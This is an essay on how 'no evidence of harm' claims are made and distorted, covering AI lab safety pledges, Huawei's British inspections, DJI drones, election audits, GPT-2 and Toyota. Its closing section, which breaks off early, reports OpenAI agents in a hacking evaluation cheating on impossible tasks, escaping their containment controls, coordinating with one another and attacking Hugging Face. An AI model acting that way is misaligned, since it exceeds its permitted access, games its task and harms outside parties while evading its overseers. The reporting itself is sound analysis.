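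Outsiders also have trouble checking whether the protections exist. *ChatGPT Agent*, a critical review of OpenAI's system card, argued that the security standard for High-capability models was so vague that a claim to have met it was "basically unfalsifiable from the outside".

### Rewriting the rule

A company can also change the rule before it becomes inconvenient. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define the next level, ASL-4, by the time it reached ASL-3. Obsolete reported that Anthropic had dropped this promise by the time it released Opus 4. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated, that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked, and that its board had to approve any change. It also said that its current policy defined the abilities that would require ASL-4. That was true, but the original promise also included tests that would give warning of those abilities.

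In February 2026, Anthropic made a much bigger change by withdrawing its commitment to pause the training of powerful models if their capabilities exceeded its ability to control them. Anthropic argues in the new policy that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the result could be "a world that is less safe". Critics later cited the change in a public statement calling Anthropic unsafe.

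Anthropic's argument has some merit, but the company already had competitors when it made the commitment in 2023, and the purpose of such a promise is to bind a company when keeping it is hard. Anthropic could have kept a narrower version, such as a promise to pause if its main rivals did the same. According to Axios, it called for a global pause in June 2026, which is at least consistent with the view that a pause works only if everyone joins.

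OpenAI's conduct that summer is some evidence that a short pause by one company is possible. It stopped certain training runs for two weeks after its agents broke into another company's systems, and held back some larger ones until late August. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that the pause came days after Anthropic had insisted its safety measures were strong enough that it didn't need to slow down. OpenAI still released Astra at the start of September. A delay of a few weeks is much less of a burden than an open-ended pause, so this doesn't show that Anthropic could realistically have kept its original promise.

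California's SB 53 now limits some of this freedom by letting the state seek a fine if a large developer ignores its own published framework. The developer may still rewrite the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and explains the change.

### What outside review adds

Outside experts have long taken part in these decisions, but mostly by supplying evidence. In the Opus 4 trial, for example, Deloitte graded the plans and Anthropic's executives decided what the grades meant.

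In October 2026 Anthropic gave METR, the research organisation where Ajeya Cotra works, the right to publish assessments of the company's risks without Anthropic's approval. As with incident reporting, a lack of bad news is stronger evidence of safety when the company can't suppress bad news, provided METR had enough access to find a problem.

METR still depends on Anthropic for that access, and publishing a report does not stop a release. But METR could say publicly that Anthropic had ruled out a danger on weak evidence, or had kept a protection "provisional" long after the evidence was available. Anthropic would then have to answer the criticism or change its decision.

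## Cybersecurity disputes over Huawei, DJI drones and voting machines

From 2010, Britain used this kind of outside review on Huawei, a Chinese manufacturer, with government-cleared inspectors examining its telephone-network equipment. The inspectors came to trust the equipment less, but they never concluded that anyone had sabotaged it. In the United States, officials restricted drones made by DJI, another Chinese company, and published much less evidence about the products. In disputes over American voting machines, people often make the opposite mistake and treat a lack of evidence of hacking as proof that the election result is right.

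### Huawei in Britain

Huawei owned and paid for the inspectors' laboratory, the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, approved its programme of work, and auditors checked each year that Huawei's headquarters wasn't interfering. An oversight board told the government how well the arrangement was managing the risks. A senior GCHQ official chaired the board and a Huawei executive was deputy chair. All the members, including the Huawei executive, agreed on the critical reports.

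| Report | The board's conclusion | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 to 2017 | Risks "sufficiently mitigated" | HCSEC was doing its job |
| 2018 | "Limited assurance" | Inspectors could not match the code they read to the software in use |
| 2019 | "Limited assurance" | Serious engineering defects and no credible plan to fix them |
| 2020 | "Limited assurance" | Little progress, and new critical flaws |
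| 2021 | "No overall improvement" in quality | Huawei fixed known faults, but inspectors kept finding others |

The HCSEC Oversight Board was satisfied in its *1st Annual Report* and again in its *Annual Report 2016*. Inspectors had evaluated ten products in 2015, and three of the flaws they found needed special action in live networks. All complex software has flaws, so finding and fixing them was a sign that the system worked. The board reached the same conclusion in its 2017 report.

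The change in 2018 was mainly about whether the inspectors had been reading the right code. Programmers write human-readable source code, which other software turns into a binary, the file of instructions that the equipment runs. HCSEC's findings about source code apply to a live network only if the binary running there was built from that code. The usual check is to rebuild the binary from the same source and compare the two, but Huawei's own engineers could not reliably build the same binary twice.

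The board had known about this in 2017 and warned that it limited any assurance, but had not changed its overall conclusion. By the *Annual Report 2018*, Huawei had examined four products from different parts of its range and found the problem in all of them. The NCSC had also found that some security-critical software from another supplier would lose its long-term support in 2020, while Huawei often planned to keep products that used it in service after that. The board said it could now give "only limited assurance" that the risks were under control.

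### What the inspectors found

The *Annual Report 2019* describes a comparison of two versions of the software in a 4G base station. The later version was supposed to include Huawei's improvements. The earlier one contained 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, in four different versions. The later one had only six copies, but it appeared to contain code with ten publicly known OpenSSL flaws, some dating to 2006.

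Huawei had rules against using certain memory functions that make software easier to attack. In one part of the base station that handled outside traffic, about 11% of the calls to one family of memory functions still used unsafe versions. In some code, an unsafe function had been given the name of a safe one. The board thought developers might in some cases be hiding bad practice instead of fixing it.

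These flaws were demonstrated hazards, because an attacker who knew about them and could reach the equipment might be able to shut down part of a network or read its traffic. "Limited assurance" therefore covered both evidence of bad engineering and a lack of evidence about which code was running.

The NCSC did not believe that the defects were "a result of Chinese state interference". They looked like the result of ordinary incompetence, though many kinds of attacker could exploit them. That judgement covered only the defects that inspectors had found. It did not rule out a backdoor, a deliberately hidden way into the equipment, because someone could have added one to a binary without leaving a trace in the source code. The inspectors' failure to find a backdoor was therefore weaker evidence against one than it would have been with a reliable build process. But an honest company with a messy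 build process would have failed the same check, so Huawei's failing it was little evidence that a backdoor existed.

In 2019 inspectors found significantly more flaws than the year before. According to the *Annual Report 2020*, the NCSC attributed the rise to HCSEC's growing skill and to some badly written components, and did not think Huawei's products had got worse. It knew of no one exploiting the flaws in Britain. HCSEC had also matched source code to binaries for eight product builds. However, the new flaws included critical ones in broadband equipment, and Huawei's repair introduced another major problem. The *Annual Report 2021* credits Huawei with sustained progress on known faults.

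British operators kept using the equipment throughout. In 2019 the board said it could offer even limited assurance only because HCSEC understood the defects fairly well and the NCSC could direct repairs in an emergency. It expected products new to Britain to be harder to manage.

### How newspapers put it

Computing's headline *Government report warns of security risks posed by Huawei hardware* fairly described the 2018 report, which did refer to new risks in British networks. The following year, Li and Soo's *UK chides Huawei equipment security flaws, rules out Chinese state* reported in the South China Morning Post that the watchdog had "ruled out" state interference as the cause of the defects. That is stronger than the NCSC's statement that it did not believe the state was responsible.

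Computer Weekly's *NCSC sees no 'significant improvement' in Huawei's overall security practices* made the 2020 report sound more reassuring than it was. Its summary said the report had found all perceived risks "manageable", but the board could give only limited assurance of that. The NCSC did think its arrangement was the best way to manage the risk, but the arrangement may still not have been good enough.

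Lawyers at Skadden wrote in *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019) that the 2019 report "bolsters" the concerns of American officials. The report supported the concern that Huawei's equipment was easy to attack. The officials had also warned that Beijing could use Huawei to spy, and the report gave evidence that Beijing had an opportunity to do so, but no evidence that it had tried.

### Why Britain ordered the equipment out

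In January 2020 the British government decided that Huawei could supply up to 35% of the outer parts of the country's 5G networks, but nothing in their core. In May the United States tightened its sanctions, which made it much harder for Huawei to obtain chips designed or made with American technology. On 14 July Oliver Dowden, the minister responsible for telecommunications, announced that operators could not buy Huawei's 5G equipment after the end of the year and had to remove any they already had by the end of 2027.

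The government said that Huawei would have to redesign its products around unfamiliar parts, and that the NCSC could no longer be confident of assessing them. In late 2019, HCSEC had already seen Huawei replacing American components under earlier sanctions. Inspectors expected to need more work to reach the same confidence in the modified products, and this might limit how many Britain could use. The oversight board had no input into the July decision.

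The official case was therefore that nobody could assure the safety of future equipment. Operators had more than seven years to remove the existing equipment, which would have been odd if ministers had thought it too dangerous to run. The technical argument may not have been the only reason for the decision, because the American government had pressed for a ban and some of the governing party's MPs had threatened to rebel. But no inspector had found a backdoor that summer, and the government did not need one to justify its decision. For ten years, operators had been able to use Huawei's products while inspectors looked for problems, but its 5G equipment was now excluded by default.

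### DJI and section 1709

In the United States, a device that sends radio signals, such as a drone, generally needs approval from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) before anyone can sell it. The FCC cannot approve new equipment on its "Covered List", which is for products that pose an "unacceptable risk" to national security. Section 1709 of the defence act for 2025, which became law in December 2024, set up a process for deciding whether to add the Chinese drone makers DJI and Autel to the list.

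sUAS News' *US Lawmakers Propose Strict Scrutiny of DJI and Autel Drones* (2024) reproduces the text. A national security agency had one year to determine whether the companies' equipment posed an unacceptable risk. There were three possible outcomes:

- if the agency found such a risk, the FCC had to list the equipment within 30 days
- if it found none, it had to report to Congress, and other security agencies had 180 days to review the finding
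- if no agency decided within the year, the FCC had to list the equipment anyway

The United States National Drone Association, which supported the law, said it required the FCC to list technology from DJI and the other named companies unless an agency cleared it. The law gave DJI nothing to file and no way to make an agency begin a review. Tom's Hardware's *DJI narrowly escapes U.S. drone ban, for now* was less accurate in saying that the company had a year to "demonstrate" that its products were not a threat.

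Section 1709 split the burden of proof. An agency had to carry out the audit, but DJI would be banned by default if the agency did nothing. DJI complained about this and repeatedly asked the government to start an audit.

### The finding of December 2025

The default never took effect. On 22 December 2025, just before the year ran out, the FCC added DJI and Autel to the list because it had received a positive finding of risk. *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Addition of Uncrewed Aircraft Systems* (2025) reproduces the finding in full. A group of government agencies had determined that all drones made outside the United States, their critical parts, and everything named in section 1709 posed an unacceptable risk. The law called for a decision by a security agency, and the FCC reasoned that the group's finding was enough because several such agencies had agreed with it.

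So people who said that DJI had been banned by default were wrong about the legal basis. They were closer to the truth about the audit. Section 1709 told an agency to "determine" the risk and did not explicitly require it to test anything, and the published finding does not cite a test of any DJI product. It relies on more general evidence:

- drones have killed many people in Ukraine and Gaza, and drug cartels use them for smuggling
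- crowds at the 2026 World Cup and the 2028 Olympics would be vulnerable to attack
- some foreign governments can force companies to hand over data or change a drone's software remotely
- the country needs its own drone industry in case of war

Most of this would be true whether or not DJI's drones had any security flaw. The point about foreign governments is the most relevant to DJI, which is subject to Chinese law, and a plausible route to harm can justify a precaution before anyone proves misuse. On this point, though, the agencies said only that the government "has no assurance" that certain states would not tamper with devices or withhold updates. The point is also a poor reason to restrict a drone from a friendly country whose government has no such powers. The industrial argument does cover that drone, because a country cut off from foreign suppliers in a war would need its own factories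 even if every imported drone were secure.

Officials may have had unpublished evidence that outsiders can't assess. Section 1709 allowed the report due to Congress to include a classified annex. DJI objected that the government had not disclosed what it relied on.

Earlier tests of DJI's products had given mixed results. In 2020 the French security firm Synacktiv found that DJI's Android app could install updates without going through Google's app store, so the company could change what the app did on a customer's phone. A Pentagon analysis that became public in 2021 found no malicious code in two DJI models built for government users, although the Pentagon then disowned the release of the analysis and said DJI's products were still a potential threat. These findings are compatible, since software can have a feature that is open to abuse even if nobody has abused it. The findings were several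 years old by 2025, which was a good reason to do the audit DJI wanted.

The listing was narrower than many people feared. It stopped the FCC from approving new models, but owners could keep flying their drones and shops could keep selling models that were already approved.

### Exemptions in 2026

The FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Exemption of Certain Uncrewed Aircraft* (2026), dated 7 January, reports that some of the drones in the December finding were removed from the list because the Pentagon had determined that two groups of drones and parts did not pose an unacceptable risk. The first group is the products on the Pentagon's own "Blue UAS" list, which have been through security checks that include attempts by testers to break in. The second is products that count as American-made under government buying rules, meaning they are manufactured in the United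 States and more than 65% of their cost comes from domestic components.

These exemptions rested on very different evidence. A place on the Blue UAS list is positive evidence of security, because the testers might have found a flaw but did not. American-made products were exempted because they supported the domestic drone industry, and a product could qualify without any security test, even if foreign components made up as much as about a third of its cost.

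In March the FCC began exempting individual foreign models that had received "conditional approval" from the Pentagon or the Department of Homeland Security. By the FCC's (2026) update of 21 July, toy drones were also exempt. The Pentagon extended its January exemptions until the start of 2028 and removed the end date from the drones' conditional approvals. A maker keeps its approval as long as it follows its plan to move production to the United States, its products pass updated vetting, and its application turns out to be truthful.

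None of these exemptions applies to equipment named in section 1709, so DJI and Autel remained on the list.

In practice, the December finding keeps a foreign drone off the list of approved products until an agency clears it. A government can defend such a rule without claiming that every foreign drone is dangerous. But the law on the Covered List requires a finding of "unacceptable risk", so the agencies had to describe a lack of assurance, together with an industrial policy, as a danger. Section 1709's default would also have put DJI on the Covered List, but the stated reason would have been that no agency had decided.

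### "No evidence of hacking"

After a close American election, officials can often say that nobody has found evidence of hacking, but that doesn't establish that the right person won. Investigators may have been unlikely to detect an attack, and ordinary mistakes can also produce a wrong result.

In 2006 Vern Buchanan won a seat in Congress from Florida by 369 votes. In Sarasota County, about 18,000 people who used touchscreen machines had no recorded vote in that race, far more than usual. The machines kept no paper record that voters could check, so nobody could later determine what those people had chosen. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, tested the machines and found no sign that they were to blame, but said its tests could not provide absolute assurance. Political scientists who studied the ballots attributed most of the missing votes to a confusing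 screen layout that made the race easy to overlook. If they are right, the layout may have changed who won even though the machines worked and nobody hacked them.

A losing candidate who challenges an election result in court normally has to prove that something went wrong, and the result stands if the evidence is inconclusive. With paperless voting machines, proving this can be impossible because there is no paper record that could settle the matter.

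Philip Stark, a statistician, and David Wagner, a computer scientist, proposed a different burden of proof in *Evidence-Based Elections* (2012). They argued that officials should have to produce convincing positive evidence that the declared winner really won, or admit that they can't, even when there is no sign of fraud. Stark and Wagner thought governments spent too much effort certifying voting machines before elections and too little checking the results afterwards.

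Their proposal has three parts. The voting system must keep a record that does not depend on software, usually a paper ballot that the voter has marked or checked. Officials then examine whether the paper is complete and secure, for instance by comparing the number of ballots with the number of voters who signed in. Finally, they use a risk-limiting audit to check the declared result against the paper.

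### How a risk-limiting audit works

A risk-limiting audit checks a random sample of paper ballots and keeps going until the evidence for the declared winner is strong enough. If it never becomes strong enough, officials count every ballot by hand, and the hand count decides the election. The "risk limit," which officials choose in advance, is the largest chance that the audit will confirm a declared winner who actually lost.

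Suppose Ann and Ben are the only candidates, the machines give Ann 60% of the votes, and the risk limit is 5%. Under BRAVO, a method that Mark Lindeman, Stark and Vincent Yates published in 2012, the auditors start with a score of 1 and draw ballots at random:

- for each ballot for Ann, they multiply the score by 0.6/0.5, which is 1.2
- for each ballot for Ben, they multiply it by 0.4/0.5, which is 0.8
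- if the score reaches 1/0.05, which is 20, they stop and confirm Ann's win

If 60 of the first 100 ballots are for Ann, the score is 1.2⁶⁰ × 0.8⁴⁰, or about 7.5, and the auditors have to continue. If the sample reaches 150 ballots with 90 for Ann, the score is about 20.5, and they can stop.

To see why this works, suppose the race was really a tie. Each ballot would then be equally likely to raise or lower the score by 20%, so on average the score would stay at 1. The auditors would be like a gambler who starts with $1 and makes only fair bets, whose chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. If Ann had actually lost, the bets would be worse than fair and the chance would be even smaller.

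The audit has a sensitivity of at least 95% for a wrong winner, whether the cause was an attack, a software bug or an unscanned box of ballots. Investigators who find "no evidence of hacking" can rarely give such a figure. The 5% is the maximum chance that the audit would miss a wrong winner. As with the rule of three, it is not the chance that this particular result is wrong.

The number of ballots the audit must check depends mainly on the margin. If the reported result is accurate, the audit needs about 150 ballots on average when the winner has 60% of the vote, but about 15,000 when the winner has 51%. An unlucky sample can increase the number. Needing to draw more ballots is not a finding of fraud, and even a full hand count may confirm that the machines were right.

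### The 2020 election

On 12 November 2020, nine days after the presidential election, a group of federal, state and industry election officials called it "the most secure in American history". They said there was "no evidence" that any voting system had lost or changed votes or been compromised. The officials acknowledged that much of the checking was still under way, so the lack of evidence did not yet prove much. They also pointed out that every state with a close result had paper records it could recount, which was a better reason for confidence.

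President Donald Trump and his supporters claimed that machines had switched votes to Joe Biden. Some cited real security flaws that researchers had found in voting equipment over many years. On 16 November, 59 election security specialists, including Stark, replied in an open letter that they knew of "no credible evidence" that anyone had altered the outcome in any state by technical means. Many of them had spent their careers exposing such flaws. They explained that the existence of a flaw does not show that anyone exploited it, let alone that it changed who won.

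Georgia soon produced much stronger evidence. Biden led there by about a quarter of a percentage point, and at that margin BRAVO would have had to sample around a million ballots on average. Officials instead counted all five million by hand. They found nearly 6,000 ballots that four counties had left out of their first totals. Adding them reduced Biden's lead, but he still won by about 12,000 votes. If the counting machines had switched enough votes to change the winner, the hand count would have shown it. On 1 December William Barr, Trump's attorney general, said that the Justice Department had not seen fraud on a scale that could have changed the national result.

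Stark did not think Georgia had met his own standard. Most people who voted in person there made their choices on a touchscreen machine, which printed a ballot for them to check. If a hacked machine had printed the wrong name, the hand count would have repeated the error unless the voter noticed, and voters often don't. In a mock election run by researchers at the University of Michigan, the machines changed one vote on every printed ballot, and only about 7% of voters told a poll worker when no one had prompted them to check.

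This is a real gap in the evidence, but Georgia would have had the same gap in an honest election, so it is not evidence of fraud. In Louisiana, most people voted on machines that kept no paper record, so nobody could audit those votes properly, and Trump won the state by nearly 19 percentage points. Anyone who thinks the gap in Georgia shows that Biden cheated would have to say the same of Trump in Louisiana.

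In 2022 the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, confirmed serious flaws in the type of touchscreen Georgia used and urged states to fix them, but said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited them in an election. Georgia could meet Stark's standard by having most voters mark paper ballots by hand, without deciding whether anyone had attacked the touchscreens.

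## How reports and campaigns turn one claim into the other

A single newspaper headline turned British officials' doubt that China was behind Huawei's security flaws into a ruling that it wasn't. More often, a claim passes through several people. A researcher writes a careful sentence, a press officer shortens it, a headline writer shortens it again, a campaigner turns it into a slogan, and an opponent attacks the slogan. Any of them can change "we don't know" to "yes" or "no", and readers can often tell who did by comparing the wordings.

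### Press releases and the news

Petroc Sumner, a psychologist at Cardiff University, and colleagues tried to find where exaggeration enters health news. For a 2014 study in the medical journal *BMJ*, they collected 462 press releases on health research issued by 20 leading British universities in 2011, along with the scientific papers behind them and 668 news stories that followed. They counted a release or story as exaggerated if it went further than the paper in any of three ways. One was claiming a cause when the paper had found only a correlation. For example, a paper might report that people who ate more nuts had fewer heart attacks, and the release might say that nuts prevent heart attacks.

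| Kind of exaggeration | Share of press releases | Share of news stories after an exaggerated release | Share of news stories after a careful release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Cause claimed from a correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Conclusions about people from animal research | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Much of the exaggeration that scientists blame on journalists was therefore already in press releases from the scientists' own universities. Studies with exaggerated releases didn't clearly get more coverage. But the *BMJ* study found only a correlation. Press officers and reporters may both be prone to overstate certain findings, in which case more careful releases would make less difference than the table suggests.

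The Cardiff group tested this in a randomised trial, *Claims of causality in health news* (Adams and colleagues, 2019). Nine press offices sent in 312 draft releases. The researchers suggested changes to some, chosen at random, such as writing "may" when the evidence was only a correlation, or adding a sentence saying the study could not show cause and effect. News headlines matched the evidence 56% of the time when the researchers had suggested more accurate wording for the release, and 52% when they hadn't.

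The difference is small, partly because press officers could reject the suggestions and some of the other releases were careful anyway. When the researchers grouped releases by their final wording, headlines matched the evidence 60% of the time after an accurate release and 32% after an inaccurate one. About 20% of stories repeated an explicit warning about cause and effect if the release had one, and almost none included one otherwise. These larger differences are less trustworthy because the press offices had chosen which releases to change. The trial's most useful result may be that careful releases got about as much coverage as the others, so press officers can keep the "may" without losing much coverage.

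### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a short prompt with several paragraphs of plausible English. It published a version about a twelfth of the size and withheld the full model. In *Better Language Models and Their Implications* (2019), OpenAI cited "concerns about malicious applications of the technology", such as fake news articles, impersonation and automated spam. It called the decision an experiment and wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today".

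OpenAI was describing a plausible hazard and a precaution it had doubts about. Jack Clark, its policy director, was saying that OpenAI lacked assurance when he told the Guardian that if nobody can anticipate everything a model can do, "you have to prod it to see what it can do".

The headlines differed in how much of this they kept:

- **The Guardian:** "New AI fake text generator may be too dangerous to release, say creators"
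- **TechCrunch:** "OpenAI built a text generator so good, it's considered too dangerous to release"
- **Wired:** "The AI Text Generator That's Too Dangerous to Make Public"

The Guardian kept a "may" and said whose opinion it was. TechCrunch dropped the "may" and left it unclear who considered the model dangerous. Wired stated the danger as a fact. The British newspaper Metro went further and told readers that the program was so powerful it had to be locked up for the good of humanity. OpenAI's announcement didn't contain the phrase "too dangerous", so in this case the claim changed in the reporting. OpenAI contributed to the change by demonstrating the full model to reporters while withholding it from most researchers, since people tend to assume that a company wouldn't hide something harmless.

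The rebuttals came within days. Anima Anandkumar, who led machine learning research at the chipmaker Nvidia, accused OpenAI of hyping its work and spreading fear while preventing other scientists from checking it. Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, pointed out that every new human could also spread fake news and asked whether people should stop having babies. LeCun's joke was a fair answer to both the headlines and OpenAI's real argument, because the mere possibility of misuse is too weak a reason to withhold anything. OpenAI needed to say how much easier GPT-2 would make misuse, which it didn't know in February.

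OpenAI spent the next nine months finding out, and released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August. By November, researchers at Cornell University had found that people rated the full model's writing 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, only slightly above the 6.72 they gave the August version. A group at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, but OpenAI thought that wasn't good enough to rely on alone. Two graduate students, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had already built and published their own copy of the full model, so withholding the original no longer achieved much.

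On 5 November 2019 OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, reporting "no strong evidence of misuse so far" and adding that "we cannot be aware of all threats". It had more evidence of a hazard than in February, when it withheld the model, but it released the model because the added risk seemed small and others could already copy it. People still cite GPT-2 as a false alarm, on the grounds that OpenAI called it too dangerous, then released it, and nothing terrible happened. That account leaves out OpenAI's evidence and its reasons for the release, as does the "too dangerous" headline.

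### Toyota's electronic throttle

In the Toyota case, an official made the opposite mistake while presenting the study that should have prevented it. By 2010, thousands of American drivers had complained that their Toyotas sped up on their own. Toyota had recalled millions of cars because the accelerator pedal could stick or get trapped by a floor mat. Many people suspected the electronic throttle, in which a computer controls how much air enters the engine based on the pedal's position. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, asked NASA to investigate.

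NASA's engineers worked for about ten months and searched more than 280,000 lines of software. They thought of two ways the electronics could open the throttle without recording a fault. In one, two electrical faults in the pedal sensors would together imitate a normal signal. In the other, the main processor would malfunction and the backup system would fail to detect it. The engineers found no sign in the warranty records that the first was happening on the road, and no path through the software that would cause the second. They wrote that it was not realistic to try to prove the electronics couldn't be responsible, and that the lack of proof against the throttle "does not vindicate the system".

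On 8 February 2011 Ray LaHood, the transportation secretary, presented the results. "There is no electronic-based cause for unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas," he said. The department's press release included both this careless claim and a more careful one from Michael Kirsch, who said the NASA team he led had found "no evidence" of an electronic malfunction behind the large accelerations. The New York Times used the careless version in its headline, "Electronic Flaws Did Not Cause Toyota Problems, U.S. Says", though it attributed the claim to the government.

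LaHood did have some positive evidence for his claim. NHTSA had examined the data recorders of 58 Toyotas whose drivers reported sudden acceleration, and in most of them the driver had not touched the brake. This suggests that many drivers had pressed the wrong pedal, but it doesn't rule out a rarer electronic fault in some of the others.

An Oklahoma jury considered that possibility in October 2013. In 2007, Jean Bookout was leaving a highway in her 2005 Camry when, by her account, the car would not slow down. It left a skid mark about 150 feet long and hit an embankment. Bookout was badly hurt and her passenger, Barbara Schwarz, died. Toyota argued that Bookout had pressed the wrong pedal.

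Michael Barr, a software engineer who testified for Bookout and Schwarz's family, had spent well over a year studying Toyota's code with colleagues. He told the jury that a single flipped bit in the computer's memory could stop a task that controlled the throttle and ran several of the safety checks. In tests on real Camrys, stopping that task could leave the throttle open. Barr also said NASA had wrongly believed that the memory could detect and repair flipped bits. If so, NASA's failure to find a dangerous path through the software was weaker evidence of safety than it had seemed in 2011.

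The jury held Toyota responsible, awarded $3 million and found that the company had acted with reckless disregard for others. Toyota settled before the jury decided on punitive damages. A flipped bit leaves no trace once the engine is off, so nobody could show that one had occurred in Bookout's car. But the jurors only had to decide what was more likely than not. The trial added a detailed mechanism and evidence of poor engineering to what NASA had found, and it made LaHood's announcement look worse. The trial didn't show that software had caused many of the accelerations.

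### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which is three sentences long. The signatories write that Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could concentrate power and escape human control, "yet races to build ...". They accuse the company of using "safety branding" while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for regulation that suits it. They conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" and that people must reject its "reckless attempt to amass power".

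| What the signatories allege | Kind of claim |
|---|---|
| Anthropic is racing to build self-improving AI | Dangerous conduct |
| It is reckless | Dangerous conduct, because it knows the risk |
| It weakened its safety pledges | Missing assurance |
| It lobbied for self-serving regulation | Partly missing assurance, since weaker laws mean weaker outside checks |
| It uses safety branding | Misleading promotion |
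| It is "not a safe AI company" | Could be any of these |

None of the allegations is about a fault in a Claude model, although Anthropic had by then reported that some of its models had broken into outside systems. The claim about racing has good support. According to *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), a press release from the Future of Life Institute, whose leaders are among the signatories, Anthropic told investors that Claude writes over 90% of its own code and that the company might soon meet its own definition of AI dramatically accelerating progress. This is evidence that Anthropic is building what it warns about. The claim that this will end in a loss of control is a prediction, and the signatories base it on Anthropic's own warning.

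The last allegation is ambiguous, which probably helped to recruit people. Constantin (2026) notes in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the signatories include both AI safety researchers and "accelerationists", who want AI built as fast as possible. Someone who runs a campaign to pause AI may well mean that Anthropic could get everybody killed. An accelerationist is more likely to mean that the company wants too much power or that its safety talk is insincere. The statement had about 430 signatures by the evening of 19 November (Frank, 2026, *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart*) and more than 1,000 within a week. The total doesn't show how many signatories think the models are dangerous.

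The wording grew stronger as other people repeated it. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the organisers' own press release, used the most ambiguous phrase as its title. The Future of Life Institute opened its release by saying experts agree that the pursuit of self-improving AI "will rapidly create systems we cannot control". The statement had used "could" and attributed the warning to Anthropic. The institute also quoted a call to "curb Anthropic's political influence" that isn't in the published text. The headline on Constantin's article then shortened "not a safe AI company" to "unsafe", which rules out the reading that Anthropic merely hasn't been shown to be safe.

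On the day of the share sale, about a hundred people protested outside Anthropic's offices, and AFP's *'We don't want to die'* (2026) took its headline from their slogan, which presupposes the danger. But the claim doesn't always get stronger. Bond (2026), in *Critics are worried about Anthropic's influence after first day of public trading*, described protests about whether the company could be "a responsible steward" of the technology, which is milder than what the signatories wrote.

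Anthropic had answered similar criticism before the statement appeared. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* quotes a spokesperson who wanted the industry to agree on a "lawful, verifiable" way to pace the release of powerful models. Safeguards are a good answer to someone who thinks Claude is dangerous to use, but the signatories object to what Anthropic is building next. A call for an industry agreement won't persuade them either, since they accuse the company of lobbying for rules that suit it.

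Another common rebuttal is that Anthropic's warnings are advertising, meant to make its products sound frighteningly good. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) describes the critics' charge as one of "doom marketing". OpenAI faced the same accusation over GPT-2. Marketing can't explain all of the warnings. Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* describes more than 90 pages of risks in Anthropic's share filing, including "existential risks to humanity". But a filing is weak evidence of how likely a disaster is, because investors can sue over a risk that a company leaves out, so lawyers list remote ones too.

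If "not a safe AI company" means that nobody has shown Anthropic can build self-improving AI safely, Anthropic hardly disputes it. That is enough to reject the label, because a company that uses its safety to attract investors and staff takes on the burden of showing that it is safe. The signatories say they singled out Anthropic because it "uniquely portrays itself as an AI safety company". To show that Anthropic makes a catastrophe more likely, one would also have to know what its rivals would do if it stopped. Anthropic raised this question in February when it dropped its promise to pause. The signatories acknowledge that the rivals are racing too, but their three-sentence statement leaves no space to answer the question.

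### Questions to ask

A reader who meets a sentence of this kind can usually find the weak point with a few questions.

- **Is it about the system or about the search?** Putting "we found" in front is a quick test. "We found no electronic cause" would have been true of the Toyotas, and LaHood's version went further than that.
- **Who wrote the strongest word?** The headline of Combs (2026), in *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say*, gives that verdict to the petitioners as a group. In the Future of Life Institute's release, the words about loved ones come from one signatory, Max Tegmark, who asked people to "consider whether" the return was worth the risk.
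- **Did "could" become "did"?** After the Bookout trial the trade magazine EE Times ran the headline "Toyota Case: Single Bit Flip That Killed". Barr had shown that a flipped bit could open the throttle, and the jury had found for his side, but no one had detected such a flip in Bookout's car.
- **Would anyone have noticed?** OpenAI saw no strong evidence that people were misusing GPT-2. Spam doesn't come with the name of the program that wrote it, and OpenAI had not yet released the full model, so misuse could easily have escaped it.
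- **Safe compared with what?** In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), three companies got failing grades, and Anthropic was not among them. That doesn't contradict the statement its leaders signed four months later. As Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, argues, a company can be the best available and still not be good enough.
- **Does the decision need the stronger claim?** NHTSA has to show that a car has a defect before it can order a recall, so "NASA found no electronic defect" was reason enough not to order one. LaHood could have announced exactly that.

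## The Hugging Face break-in: what was shown and what was not

In July 2026, several hundred AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody disputes this, but people have drawn very different conclusions from it.

On 7 July OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents, each intended to work alone, in a cybersecurity evaluation called ExploitGym. Each agent gets a program with a known weakness and must use that weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag". An estimated 30% to 40% of the programs are impossible to break in the required way, though ExploitGym's designers didn't plan this. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. They got past the controls that should have contained them, found one another and began to plan together. On 11 July hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, which cut off their access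 two days later. OpenAI announced the break-in on 21 July (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

OpenAI then let three outside researchers work at its offices for six days. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra came from METR, and Ryan Greenblatt from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), drew on more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged and about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents did and thought.

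### What the investigators showed

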